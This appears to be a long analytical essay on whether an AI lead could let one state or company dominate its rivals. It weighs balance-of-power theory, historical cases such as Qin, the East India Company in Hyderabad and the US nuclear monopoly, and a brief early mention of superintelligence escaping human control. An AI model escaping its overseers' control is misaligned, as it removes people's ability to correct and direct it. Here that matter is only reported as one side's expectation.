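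He does not think the American victory is certain. He thinks China could build data centres and power stations faster than the United States and steal whatever else it needed. The key algorithmic ideas, he says, could be passed on in a one-hour call, and a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion. His argument for dominance therefore depends on American developers becoming much better at keeping secrets than he thought they were in 2024.

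The argument also depends on people staying in control of what they build. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect superintelligence to escape human control. If it did, no state or company would dominate the others in any useful sense. A winning state might also be unstable at home, because whoever controlled the system could turn it against the government. Foreign rivals would then still be dominated, but by whoever had taken power.

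### The case for gradual spread

Many people who study AI do not expect it to concentrate power this far, because they think it will spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", are probably the best-known proponents of this view. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work, which is slow. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before most rebuilt their factories to make good use of them.

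Amadori and colleagues call their third category of views the replacement doctrine. Some people in this group expect AI to do nearly all human work, but don't expect it to produce weapons that would let one actor prevail over all the others, or to overturn existing relations between states.

In Katja Grace's reading group, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a team with a budget of a billion dollars. He observed that if the team became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a company that grew economically dominant was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing everyone else's. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change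 could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised people.

Christiano's calculation depends on the starting budget. A company that started with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. His point about confiscation holds whatever the budget, but it applies only to a company subject to a government stronger than itself.

The gradual spread of AI could help either the leader or its rivals. Rivals have time to respond if the leader is slow to put AI to use, but if the technology is slow to reach them, the leader benefits, as Britain did with textiles. So AI could behave like a normal technology and still make one country hegemonic. On the gradual view, however, that country could not make its position irreversible.

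The gradual view is also stronger for some uses than for others. A hospital or a bank has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can reorganise around AI, but a developer can use new systems in its own research as soon as they are ready. Armed forces fall in between. Hadshar accepts that military procurement is usually slow, but she points out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. Slow adoption by ordinary firms is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer could pull ahead of other developers.

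Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that if everyone published their algorithms and code, the race would be closer and a singleton less likely. Developers would then differ mostly in their computing power and data. He found this fairly reassuring about the risk of a small group dominating, because he thought a company was more likely to make a crucial discovery on its own than to control most of the world's computing power, which was fairly widely distributed between countries. Segal's figures suggest that most computing power was in the United States by 2025, so open algorithms would do more to stop one company from dominating than to stop the US government.

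### What would have to defeat each check

| Check | What would have to defeat it | What this presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The leader improves faster than rivals can copy, then shuts down or deters their projects | A fast and sustained intelligence explosion, and a way to find rival projects |
| Combining | The leader outweighs all its rivals together, buys off a member they need, or acts before they agree | A very large share of world capability, a divided coalition, or a surprise |
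| Withholding inputs | The leader learns to make the inputs itself, or brings the suppliers into its project | New factories that work before existing equipment wears out, or suppliers' governments that cooperate |
| Espionage and sabotage | AI systems guard the weights and data centres, and few people know the secrets | Defence that beats attack, and AI systems that stay loyal to the leader |
| Armed retaliation | The leader can disable or block the weapons, or rivals will not use them over this issue | Near-certainty that enough of the weapons would fail, or a demand not worth a war |
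| Host state's authority | The company captures its government, makes itself too useful to disrupt, or hides its progress | A government that notices too late or can no longer use force |

The leader's own AI systems could do much of the work of overcoming most of the checks in these rows, so the checks are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose each of the five checks on a state had an even chance of failing. If they failed independently, all five would fail about 3 percent of the time, but if a single intelligence explosion determined whether they all failed, the figure could be as high as 50 percent. The real odds are unknown, but the example shows why people who disagree about an intelligence explosion can disagree so widely about dominance.

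The limit set by the supply of chipmaking machines will probably last longer than the others in the table. Better software can improve research and hacking almost at once, but a country that has lost its supply of these machines has to build new ones, and conquest may not help. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nobody can seize a chip factory by violence, in response to people in San Francisco who expect China to invade Taiwan for its chips.

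Copying, withheld inputs and sabotage all threaten the lead. All three must fail for as long as the leader needs to stay ahead, but they don't have to stop. Rivals can keep copying if their copies always arrive too late, and spies can keep stealing secrets if the rivals lack the computing power to use them.

Alliances and nuclear weapons protect states mainly by making it riskier to impose something on them, so a dominant AI developer or state could get its way if these defences failed only on the issue in dispute. Rivals might keep enough missiles to deter an invasion and still refuse to start a nuclear war over a ban on training large models. An alliance that could defend its members' territory might be unable to stop hackers from shutting down its data centres.

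The host state can keep full authority over its company and still not help foreign rivals, because its government may approve of what the company is doing to them.

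## Comparative studies of how often a balance of power fails

Waltz thought states in every age would act to restore the balance whenever one became too strong. Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe, where every state that tried to conquer the rest failed. Political scientists have since checked the claim against older systems of states outside Europe and studied the alliances that great powers formed over five centuries. Their results mainly concern two of the six checks, combining against the leader and copying it, and neither has been as reliable as Waltz expected.

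### Seven systems outside modern Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked for balancing in systems that most scholars of international relations barely knew. Its companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains that this was necessary because European evidence cannot show that a theory developed to explain Europe holds anywhere else.

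The book's eight case studies cover seven systems: Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas around the time of Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. A group of states counts as a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account, and the system is balanced if it has two or more leading powers. The authors use hegemony in Doyle's sense, to mean control of other states' foreign policy. They class a system as a hierarchy if its strongest state dominates most of it in this way. Rome meets this standard even though the Parthian Empire, to its east, never obeyed it.

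They count a state as balancing only if it is trying to stop another from dominating the whole system, whether by making alliances, building up its own strength or copying the leader's methods. A king who joins the likely conqueror to defeat a hated neighbour is doing the opposite, which political scientists call bandwagoning.

Kaufman and colleagues report that these cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". That alone would refute the claim that balance is the normal condition, but they also asked whether states had at least tried to balance and failed. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that power naturally tends towards equilibrium. In a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, he allowed that a weaker theory might survive, one that keeps Waltz's pressures on states to resist a leader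 but drops his prediction that a balance results.

Even if all seven systems had ended in hegemony, that would be too few cases to show that a balance of power is nearly certain to fail. If balances eventually failed in two-thirds of all systems, seven independent systems would still all end in hegemony about once in every 17 tries. The seven are also not fully independent, since Persia took over lands that Assyria had ruled, and East Asia after 1300 centered on the China that earlier conquerors had unified. If there were only four independent systems, all four would end in hegemony about one time in five.

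The coding is also open to dispute, and *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) is a comment on the article, published in the same journal. Whether a king who joined an alliance was balancing depends on his aim, which ancient records seldom reveal. The studies also treat a system with one outstandingly strong state as unbalanced, though that state may only be ahead of its rivals, and they may still be able to refuse what it wants.

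### What tips a system one way or the other

Kaufman and colleagues draw on several theories to explain why some systems stay balanced and others don't. Most of the causes they consider can move a system either toward balance or away from it.

| Cause | How it protects the balance | How it helps one state dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Rivals adopt the leader's weapons and methods in time | Powerful groups at home block the necessary reforms |
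| Coalitions | Threatened states put aside their quarrels | Each state leaves the fighting to others or takes the leader's bribe |
| Administration | The conqueror cannot govern or tax distant lands | Each conquest helps to pay for the next |
| New states | Expansion brings in outsiders strong enough to resist | No strong outsiders are left |
| Beliefs | People attached to a local identity rebel | States share a culture that expects one of them to lead |

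The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's older states could not have kept a balance by themselves, and that new powers from the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored it. No new power can enter from outside today, because every state already belongs to a single global system. If AI upset the balance, the existing states would have to restore it.

The row on copying concerns political obstacles as well as technical ones. A government may know exactly how a rival raises its taxes or trains its officers but be unable to do the same because nobles or generals would lose by it. AI methods may spread faster than tax reforms, but the ministries and armies that have to use them face the same kind of resistance.

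### How Qin and Rome defeated the coalitions

Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both had constant wars, sovereign territorial states and shifting balances of power, but Europe remained divided into many states, while in China the kingdom of Qin conquered all its rivals. Hui objects to treating Europe as the rule and China as the exception.

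Hui thinks two things protect a state from a would-be conqueror. States can form coalitions, and conquest becomes harder as armies march farther from home and have to hold down more hostile people. But the conqueror can counter both by dividing its opponents, deceiving or terrorising them, and reforming its own government so that it raises more soldiers and taxes from the same population. Hui calls these reforms self-strengthening.

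Qin used all of these methods. From the 350s BC its ministers curbed the hereditary nobles, registered households for tax and military service, and promoted soldiers for success in battle. Its rivals formed several coalitions, but these kept breaking up. In the 260s BC an adviser persuaded the king to befriend distant states while attacking his neighbours. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the six other major states one after another. Qi, the farthest from Qin, stayed out of the war while the other five fell, then surrendered with hardly a fight. Ancient Chinese historians say that Qin had bribed Qi's ministers.

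Hui's argument about reform explains why each of Qin's successes made the next one easier. A state with good administrators can supply long campaigns and draw revenue from conquered land. It also needs fewer allies, so it doesn't have to share the spoils and has less to fear from desertion. Rulers in a hurry can instead hire mercenaries, borrow money and sell offices, as many European kings did, but this weakens their states in the long run.

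Hui dislikes calling such reforms internal balancing, because the term implies that a state strengthens itself only for defence, although it may also use the same army and revenue to dominate. Governments have the same difficulty interpreting one another's AI programmes. A country that builds data centres to catch up with the leader may be restoring the balance or preparing to end it, and its neighbours may not be able to tell which.

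Rome benefited from a different mistake. The Greek states of Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon in about 201 BC, just after Rome had defeated Carthage, because Philip was the more immediate danger to them. Rome defeated Philip in 197 BC. When the Seleucid king Antiochus III challenged Rome in Greece a few years later, Philip helped Rome defeat him. In 168 BC Rome abolished the Macedonian monarchy, which Philip's son then held. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a state can reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour, and then find that it has removed the strongest obstacle to the greater threat. A government that feared its neighbour's drones would have a similar reason to buy AI from a distant leader in the field.

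Qin and Rome both eventually conquered their rivals, so these cases are better evidence about how coalitions fail than about whether a leader can dominate countries it never annexes. Qin abolished the rival states and governed their land through its own officials. Rome withdrew its troops from Greece in 194 BC and created no province there for decades, but a study that records only the eventual empire omits that period.

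Whether the balance failed in ancient China also depends on when the period studied ends. Hui's European period lasted 320 years. After the same length of time, in 336 BC, China still had many independent states, so an observer there could have concluded that the balance was secure. The Chinese system lasted 435 years in all, and Europe has now gone longer than that without a single conqueror. One can therefore describe ancient China as a failure of balance or as four centuries of success, and someone worried about the next twenty years might reasonably prefer the second description.

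### Alliances against the strongest European state

In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, Levy and Thompson (2002) noted that scholars had rarely if ever tested systematically whether states balance against a concentration of power. They published the finished study in 2005. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they summarised their finding that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

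So being the strongest state in Europe was not enough to provoke a coalition. Governments generally waited until the leader was close to dominating them, and some waited longer. Prussia and Austria both sent troops to support Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, then went to war against him in 1813.

Rivals can wait more safely when a leader's advantage grows slowly. Suppose they start to organise once the leader has 40 percent of all capability, and need two years to form an alliance. If the leader gains one percentage point a year, it will have 42 percent by then, and the rivals together will still outweigh it. If it gains ten points a year, it will have 60 percent and outweigh them. Armies and fleets seldom grew that fast relative to everyone else's, but AI capability might during an intelligence explosion. Balancing that was fast enough against Louis XIV or Napoleon might then be too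 slow.

A count of alliances can also understate how well balancing works. A leader that expects its rivals to form a coalition may hold back. Then no coalition forms, and the threat that restrained the leader does not appear in the data.

### Why leading sea powers provoked fewer coalitions

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared coalitions in Europe with those in the global maritime system over the last five centuries. States often formed coalitions against the leading power in Europe, but did so much less often in the maritime system. When power there was more concentrated, these coalitions were fewer and smaller. States also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

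Levy and Thompson argue that a land power can invade its neighbours and often wants their territory, while a sea power is more interested in access to markets than in taking land from other great powers. Those great powers therefore have less reason to risk a war against a sea power.

A rival explanation is Wohlforth's argument that balancing becomes hopeless beyond a certain concentration of power, which also predicts that coalitions will shrink as the leader grows. But Levy and Thompson found that land powers did provoke coalitions when they posed comparable threats, which favours their explanation. That finding depends heavily on the threats being comparable, and a lead in warships is hard to measure on the same scale as a lead in soldiers.

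Leading sea powers did not dominate every state that failed to ally against them. Nineteenth-century Britain had the strongest navy in the world but could not have dictated Russia's domestic policy. The other great powers tolerated Britain's naval lead partly because there was so much Britain could not make them do.

### The coalition that did not form after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States without a military equal. Waltz called this condition "unnatural" and expected it to pass. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that his country's entire foreign policy aimed for a world with several poles instead of one. But France remained an American ally, and the other great powers formed no military alliance against Washington.

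Some scholars answered that states were balancing by other means. In a 2006 article, Christopher Layne describes two of these. Soft balancing uses diplomacy, international institutions and law to restrain the leading state and make its actions look illegitimate. In economic prebalancing, states delay an arms build-up while they try to close the economic and technological gap. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, reply that soft balancing is "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". They have a point, since soft balancing failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq.

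Prebalancing is more relevant to AI because it depends on followers being able to close the technological gap. It is also hard to prove, since a government would want new industries even if it had no intention of resisting anyone. If China and others have been prebalancing, an AI lead that kept growing would threaten that strategy, and they might have to confront the leader earlier than they had planned.

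Levy and Thompson do not find the missing coalition puzzling, because they think scholars wrongly applied a theory about continental Europe to a leading sea power. A related explanation is that fear of losing sovereignty drives states into military alliances, and Russia, China, France and India did not expect the United States to take theirs away. If so, a leader that leaves its rivals formally independent saves the expense of governors and garrisons and also removes one of the main reasons they would have for combining against it.

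The argument has continued as China has grown stronger. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) argues that the world is still closer to having one pole than two or several, citing America's economy, armed forces, technology firms and alliances. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a journal article on systems with three great powers, ranks China and Russia as great powers alongside the United States. It treats wealth and population as inputs to military power, not as power itself, and denies that a great power has to match the others on every measure. On that view, an AI lead would alter the balance mainly through the weapons and forces it produced. Defense Priorities (2024) argues that America's pursuit of primacy is already uniting its adversaries. If so, the coalition against the United States may have been late rather than absent.

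### Would an AI leader resemble a land power or a sea power?

An AI developer that makes its money by selling access to its models resembles a sea power. *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay on continental and maritime states, argues that the Industrial Revolution made it far easier to gain power from industry and trade than from wars that destroy wealth. An AI company's foreign customers also gain from the trade, so their governments have little reason to ally against it. A state that used its lead to forbid others from training large models would be much closer to a land power, even if it annexed no territory, because it would be deciding what they could do within their own borders.

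So the answer depends partly on what the leader wants and whether other governments can tell. Those intentions are harder to judge from a country's data centres than from its warships. A navy can blockade a port but cannot occupy an inland capital, so a country that spends its money on ships limits the harm it can do to a large state on land. Building data centres doesn't limit a country in this way, because the same chips can run a customer-service system and, hours later, look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. Distance also protects rivals less, since a cyberattack doesn't lose force as it crosses an ocean.

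In the past, land powers could intervene deeply in their neighbours' affairs but frightened them into alliances, while sea powers caused less alarm but could intervene less. A leader that wanted to dominate its rivals without annexing them would need to intervene as deeply as a land power while causing as little alarm as a sea power. AI might make this possible for a time, if rivals kept buying the leader's services and noticed only later what else its systems could do. Rivals might also make the opposite mistake and combine early against a leader that wanted only customers.

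## Historical cases of dominance over formally independent states

A list of conquests leaves out rulers who kept their thrones but could no longer refuse an outsider's demands. The East India Company's hold over the Indian state of Hyderabad is one of the clearest examples of a private company dominating a government it never abolished. Britain's influence over the Ottoman Empire and Egypt depended more on trade and loans than on garrisons, at least at first. By contrast, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was an enormous lead, but the United States got very little from Moscow with it.

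### Why Hyderabad took in the Company's army

The East India Company was a London trading firm with shareholders, directors and its own army. From 1765 it also collected Bengal's taxes. The Nizam, a hereditary ruler, controlled Hyderabad in south-central India, though it nominally belonged to the Mughal emperor. The Nizam had two dangerous neighbours, the Marathas and Tipu Sultan of Mysore.

The Company's military lead was not overwhelming. Mysore had forced it to make peace in 1769, and Indian rulers could hire Europeans to train their soldiers. The Nizam had about 15,000 men under French officers. Fraser (1865), in *Our Faithful Ally, the Nizam*, ranked them below the Company's troops but far above any others under Indian command. Fraser's father had represented the Company in Hyderabad, and Fraser may have exaggerated the French threat because he was celebrating its removal. Still, the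 Company took these troops seriously, so Indian rulers' efforts to copy European armies were working fairly well.

The Nizam feared the Marathas most. They defeated him in March 1795, made him promise them land and 31 million rupees, and held his chief minister captive. Over the next few years his court repeatedly asked the Company, which had stayed out of the war, for a full defensive alliance. It also asked whether the Company would object if he instead joined forces with Tipu, who was urging him to support a war against the Company. A coalition against the Company was therefore possible, but the Nizam would have had to risk his throne by relying on Tipu.

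In 1798 a new governor-general, the Earl of Mornington, offered the Nizam more troops if he dismissed the French. The two sides signed a treaty that September and a broader one in October 1800. Historians call this kind of arrangement a subsidiary alliance, because the Indian ruler paid a subsidy for the Company's soldiers.

| Subject | Treaty of 1798 | Treaty of 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 6,000 Company infantry, with artillery, stationed permanently in Hyderabad | 8,000 infantry and 1,000 cavalry |
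| Payment | 2,417,100 rupees a year, in quarterly instalments | All the land the Nizam had gained from Mysore in 1792 and 1799, for ever |
| Foreign relations | The Company settles his disputes with the Maratha government | The Company settles his disputes with every state, and he consults it before negotiating with any |
| Foreign officers | No Frenchmen, and no other Europeans without the Company's consent | No change |
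| Internal affairs | The troops may put down rebels but not collect taxes | The Nizam is "absolute" over his family, subjects and servants |

The clause on foreign officers ended the Nizam's attempt to build a European-style army outside the Company's control. He hesitated to carry out the clause. In October 1798 four more Company battalions reached Hyderabad, and the Resident, the Company's representative there, threatened to attack the French camp. The Nizam then dismissed the officers. Their men mutinied but surrendered their weapons, with no deaths, when they found Company troops in front and behind.

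The next year the Company invaded Mysore with the help of the Nizam's army and killed Tipu, the ruler most eager for a coalition against it. The Nizam got a share of Mysore, which he signed over to the Company sixteen months later to pay for the larger garrison. While he paid in cash, he could threaten to stop, although the Company could deduct any arrears from the tribute it owed him for another territory. He lost that leverage once the Company owned the land that funded the troops.

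### What the Nizam could still refuse

The treaty of 1800 gave the Company no say over the Nizam's ministers, but the Company soon gained one. In 1804 the Resident pressed a new Nizam to appoint Meer Allum, a friend of the British, as chief minister, and the Nizam reluctantly agreed. According to Fraser, a rival named Mahiput Ram then plotted with Maratha leaders to overthrow Meer Allum and break the alliance. The Company demanded Mahiput Ram's dismissal. Meer Allum sheltered in the Resident's grounds under a Company guard until the Nizam gave way. The Nizam then paid Meer Allum a ceremonial visit.

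This meets the test for dominance without formal control. The Nizam opposed the outcome, could not reverse it, and was under no legal duty to accept it. Foreign policy is a less clear case, because he had signed a treaty giving up his freedom to set it, and the Company was enforcing that treaty.

The Company didn't always get its way. After Meer Allum died in 1808, the Nizam eventually got his own choice of chief minister, though the Company's ally Chundoo Lall kept the executive work. In 1829 a new Nizam asked the Company to remove the European officers who supervised his tax collectors, and it agreed. Until that year, the governor-general still wrote to the Nizam as an inferior addressing royalty, even though the Nizam had already lost the power that had justified such deference.

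Hyderabad never recovered its freedom of action. In 1853 it had to assign more territory to the Company to pay for troops. Four years later, when much of the Company's army in northern India rebelled, the Nizam stayed loyal. Fraser believed that the least sign of wavering by the Nizam would have set off a revolt across southern India, though he had a motive to say so because he was pleading for British gratitude to the Nizam. If he was right, the Nizam still had a serious option of joining others against the Company almost sixty years after the first treaty, and chose not to.

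The Nizam of Hyderabad's choice to accept the East India Company's domination may have been sensible. Tipu refused the Company's terms and lost his life and his kingdom, and the Peshwa, the Maratha chief minister, lost his throne in 1818. The Nizam's dynasty ruled until India annexed Hyderabad in 1948. A ruler can knowingly accept domination by one power because he expects worse from all the others.

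### How Parliament took over the Company

Britain was slow to regulate the East India Company. By the early 1770s the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a government loan, which gave Parliament a chance to intervene. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general in Bengal with some authority over the Company's other Indian governments. It also required the directors in London to show ministers the reports from their officials in India.

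In 1783 British ministers proposed transferring the East India Company's powers to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, the king turned the House of Lords against it, and the government fell. The India Act of 1784 left the directors in charge of trade and most appointments but gave a government body, the Board of Control, final authority over war, diplomacy and revenue. Parliament did not remove the directors from the government of India until 1858, after the rebellion of 1857, when it transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown.

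The East India Company took over Bengal's taxes in 1765. Parliament passed the Regulating Act eight years later, in 1773, and created the Board of Control in 1784. Crown rule began only in 1858, ninety-three years after the takeover. Parliament's check on the Company eventually worked, since a private company no longer governed anyone in India.

The India Act of 1784 did very little to protect Hyderabad. It declared conquest in India contrary to the wishes and honour of the British nation, and it restricted the governor-general's power to start wars or guarantee the territory of Indian princes. Mornington signed the first Hyderabad treaty fourteen years later. A letter to London took about six months, so he could act first and explain afterwards. Ministers, who were at war with France, also wanted French officers out of India.

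The directors eventually turned against Mornington's expensive wars, and he went home in 1805, but his successors kept the treaties. Fraser says the British government in India considered abandoning the alliance during the quarrel over Mahiput Ram. It decided against this partly because, in fairness, it would have had to return the land.

The British government thus took over the Company's foreign power instead of giving it up, much as Forethought expects a government to take over a private AGI project. A modern government would not have to wait six months for news, so it could control an AI company more easily, but it would have no more reason to release the company's foreign dependents.

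### Trade with informal control if possible

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), Gallagher and Robinson argued that historians had missed much of the British Empire by studying only the places Britain legally owned. Between 1815 and 1880 Britain built up £1,187 million in credit abroad, and no more than a sixth of it was in the formal empire. In their view, British governments followed one policy throughout the century, using informal control where it was enough to secure trade and strategic routes and annexing territory where it wasn't.

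They also argued that control could survive without constant threats. Once a country depended heavily on foreign trade, the people who had grown rich from that trade worked in local politics to protect it. For this reason, they thought, Britain seldom needed to coerce Argentina or Brazil by the late nineteenth century. An AI company's foreign customers might similarly protect its position by lobbying their own governments to keep its services available.

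One of their examples is the commercial treaty that Britain signed with the Ottoman Empire at Balta Liman, near Istanbul, in August 1838. Like the Nizam, the Sultan feared a neighbour more than the distant power whose help he wanted. His nominal subordinate Muhammad Ali, the governor of Egypt, had defeated his army in 1832. The Sultan turned to Russia, and in 1833 they signed a treaty that Hanioğlu, in *Balta Limanı Commercial Treaty*, describes as the peak of Russia's diplomatic achievement with the Ottomans. Britain wanted to reduce Russia's influence, and the Sultan wanted more help against Egypt.

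The 1838 treaty banned commercial monopolies throughout the empire. Muhammad Ali relied on monopolies for much of his income, and an encyclopedia entry, *Balta Liman, Convention of (1838)*, says the ban was intended to weaken him. The treaty also set duties on British trade at 5 percent for imports and 12 percent for exports. A government trying to build industry would have wanted higher duties on imports than on exports, but the Ottomans could not raise the import duty without Britain's agreement.

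The Sultan gained a lot in return. British forces helped drive Muhammad Ali out of Syria in 1840, and he then accepted limits on his army. Because both sides wanted something from the treaty, its signing is weak evidence of British dominance. The events of the following years are better evidence. Ottoman officials defended some of the old monopolies and argued with British diplomats over phrases that were in the English text but not the Turkish one.

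The treaty remained in force until April 1861, according to the treaty records of the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade. Its replacement raised the import duty to 8 percent, but again only by agreement. The Ottoman government did not abolish foreigners' trading privileges on its own authority until 1914, seventy-six years after the original treaty was signed, when the European powers were at war with one another.

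France and other European states had similar treaties with the Ottomans. These powers agreed with Britain on low duties but competed over almost everything else, which left the Sultan some room to play them off against one another. Bailey (1940) notes in *The Economics of British Foreign Policy, 1825-50* that the Ottoman Empire took less than 2 percent of Britain's exports in 1827, and that the growth of this trade by 1852 helps to explain why Britain became interested in keeping the empire intact.

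### Was Britain's influence as strong as it looked?

The historian D. C. M. Platt objected in 1968 that Gallagher and Robinson had projected late-Victorian attitudes onto an earlier generation. He thought mid-Victorian officials mostly wanted equal treatment for British traders and did not consider it their job to win markets for them or manage other countries' policies. He later added that Britain's mid-century trade with Latin America was too small to support claims of economic control.

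Officials' intentions do not settle what weaker governments were able to refuse. A Sultan who cannot raise his own import duties is constrained whether or not anyone in London considers him part of an empire. Platt's point about the volume of trade is a stronger objection, because a country that buys little from Britain has little to lose by defying it. The dispute is also partly about words. Attard, in *Informal Empire*, says the central issue was whether imperial historians would accept a new concept of empire.

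Gallagher and Robinson's own examples show how uneven Britain's influence was.

| Country | What Britain wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | Low duties and an end to monopolies | The Sultan agreed by treaty |
| Russia | Free trade | Russia refused, so Britain encouraged Ottoman grain exports instead |
| United States | A supplier of raw materials for British industry | American manufacturers won protective tariffs |
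| Argentina | An open river trade in the 1840s | Britain intervened repeatedly, but the pull of trade did more than force to remove the ruler who obstructed it |
| China | A large new market | Britain fought two wars, which opened ports but brought few new customers |

Britain had the same naval and industrial strength in every case in the table. The Ottomans needed protection and gave way, whereas Russia and the United States were strong enough to refuse. Britain failed in a different way in China, where it won the wars but did not get the customers it had expected.

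### How Egypt became an occupied country

Egypt was legally an Ottoman province but largely governed itself under a ruler called the Khedive. He borrowed heavily in Europe, and by 1876 he could no longer pay. British and French officials then took control of his finances to make sure the lenders were repaid. This provoked anger against foreigners, and in 1881 army officers led by Arabi Pasha revolted.

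Gallagher and Robinson say that the British government had confused and varied motives for invading Egypt in 1882. It wanted to control the Suez Canal, get the loans repaid, and make sure France did not get there first. It planned to restore the Khedive's authority and leave. But the invasion had broken the Egyptian government so thoroughly that only British force could make it work again, so the army stayed. The prime minister, William Gladstone, said gloomily, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government."

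British officials supervised Egypt's government from 1882, although Britain had not annexed the country and did not declare a protectorate until 1914. Until then the Khedive stayed in office and the Ottoman Sultan remained the legal sovereign. British control was informal in law, but it required Britain to keep a permanent garrison and take responsibility for Egypt's debts and defence.

Egypt's case suggests why indirect rule can be unstable. The dominant state needs a local government weak enough to obey but strong enough to keep order and collect taxes. By pressing Egypt for money to pay its creditors, Britain and France helped destroy the authority of the government they relied on. The Company avoided this in Hyderabad partly by keeping troops near the capital from the start, so the Nizam's government could be unpopular without collapsing.

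An AI company or state that controlled others through their dependence on its systems might have the same difficulty. It could make a government adopt unpopular policies until voters or the army removed that government. It would then have to let the new rulers set their own policies or intervene more openly.

### What four years of nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. It had few for most of that time. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives lower totals than Gartner's historical statistics, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

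| Year | US weapons, Department of Energy | US weapons, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The department's series is probably the better one, because its totals agree with its yearly figures for weapons built and retired. Both series show a tiny stockpile that grew very quickly after 1947, and both overstate how many weapons were ready for use at first. Early in 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled.

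In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan was never adopted.

The Americans also wanted freely elected governments in eastern Europe. Stalin instead tightened his hold there, and Czechoslovakia's communists seized power in February 1948. That June he cut the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent to Britain bombers of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima, although these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. It also supplied West Berlin by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

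Iran looks more like a success. Soviet troops who had stayed after the war left in the spring of 1946, under pressure from Washington and the new United Nations. President Truman later claimed he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one. Iran had also just promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament later rejected.

The US nuclear monopoly may have helped the West keep places it already held, such as West Berlin, but it did not make Stalin withdraw from the places he held. The economist Thomas Schelling later called these tasks deterrence and compellence, and argued that compellence is usually harder because the other side has to give something up in public. A leading AI developer or state that wanted to dominate its rivals would have to rely heavily on compellence.

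### Why the monopoly bought so little

One explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. That attack would have needed well over a hundred bombs, far more than the United States had when the Berlin blockade began.

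A shortage of bombs explains American caution better than it explains Soviet defiance, because the size of the stockpile was secret. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of America's atomic energy law, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only a few officials and senior officers knew. Stalin had spies and may have guessed that the number was low. But he also made a point of seeming unimpressed, and if he thought that showing fear would invite more demands, he had reason to do so however many bombs there were.

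Restraint is another explanation. Some Americans called for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, and Truman rejected the idea. It is hard to separate restraint from scarcity, because it is easier to renounce a war you might not win. The years just after the monopoly provide a little evidence. By 1950 the United States had 299 bombs on the department's count, while CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* gives the Soviet Union five, yet the United States did not try to force the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe. A shortage of bombs therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although five Soviet bombs might have been enough to destroy London.

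The Soviet Union also had a way to retaliate without nuclear weapons. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. An American ultimatum would therefore have put America's allies at risk.

Poor intelligence limited the Americans in two ways. Their planners had little recent information about the Soviet interior, so they chose targets from old maps and captured German photographs. American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949 it still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and a government that expects four more years of advantage is under less pressure to use it now.

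All of these explanations are probably partly true, but four years of evidence is too little to show how much each one mattered. The end of the monopoly is easier to explain. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, but spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave them the American plutonium design, and they copied it closely for their first bomb.

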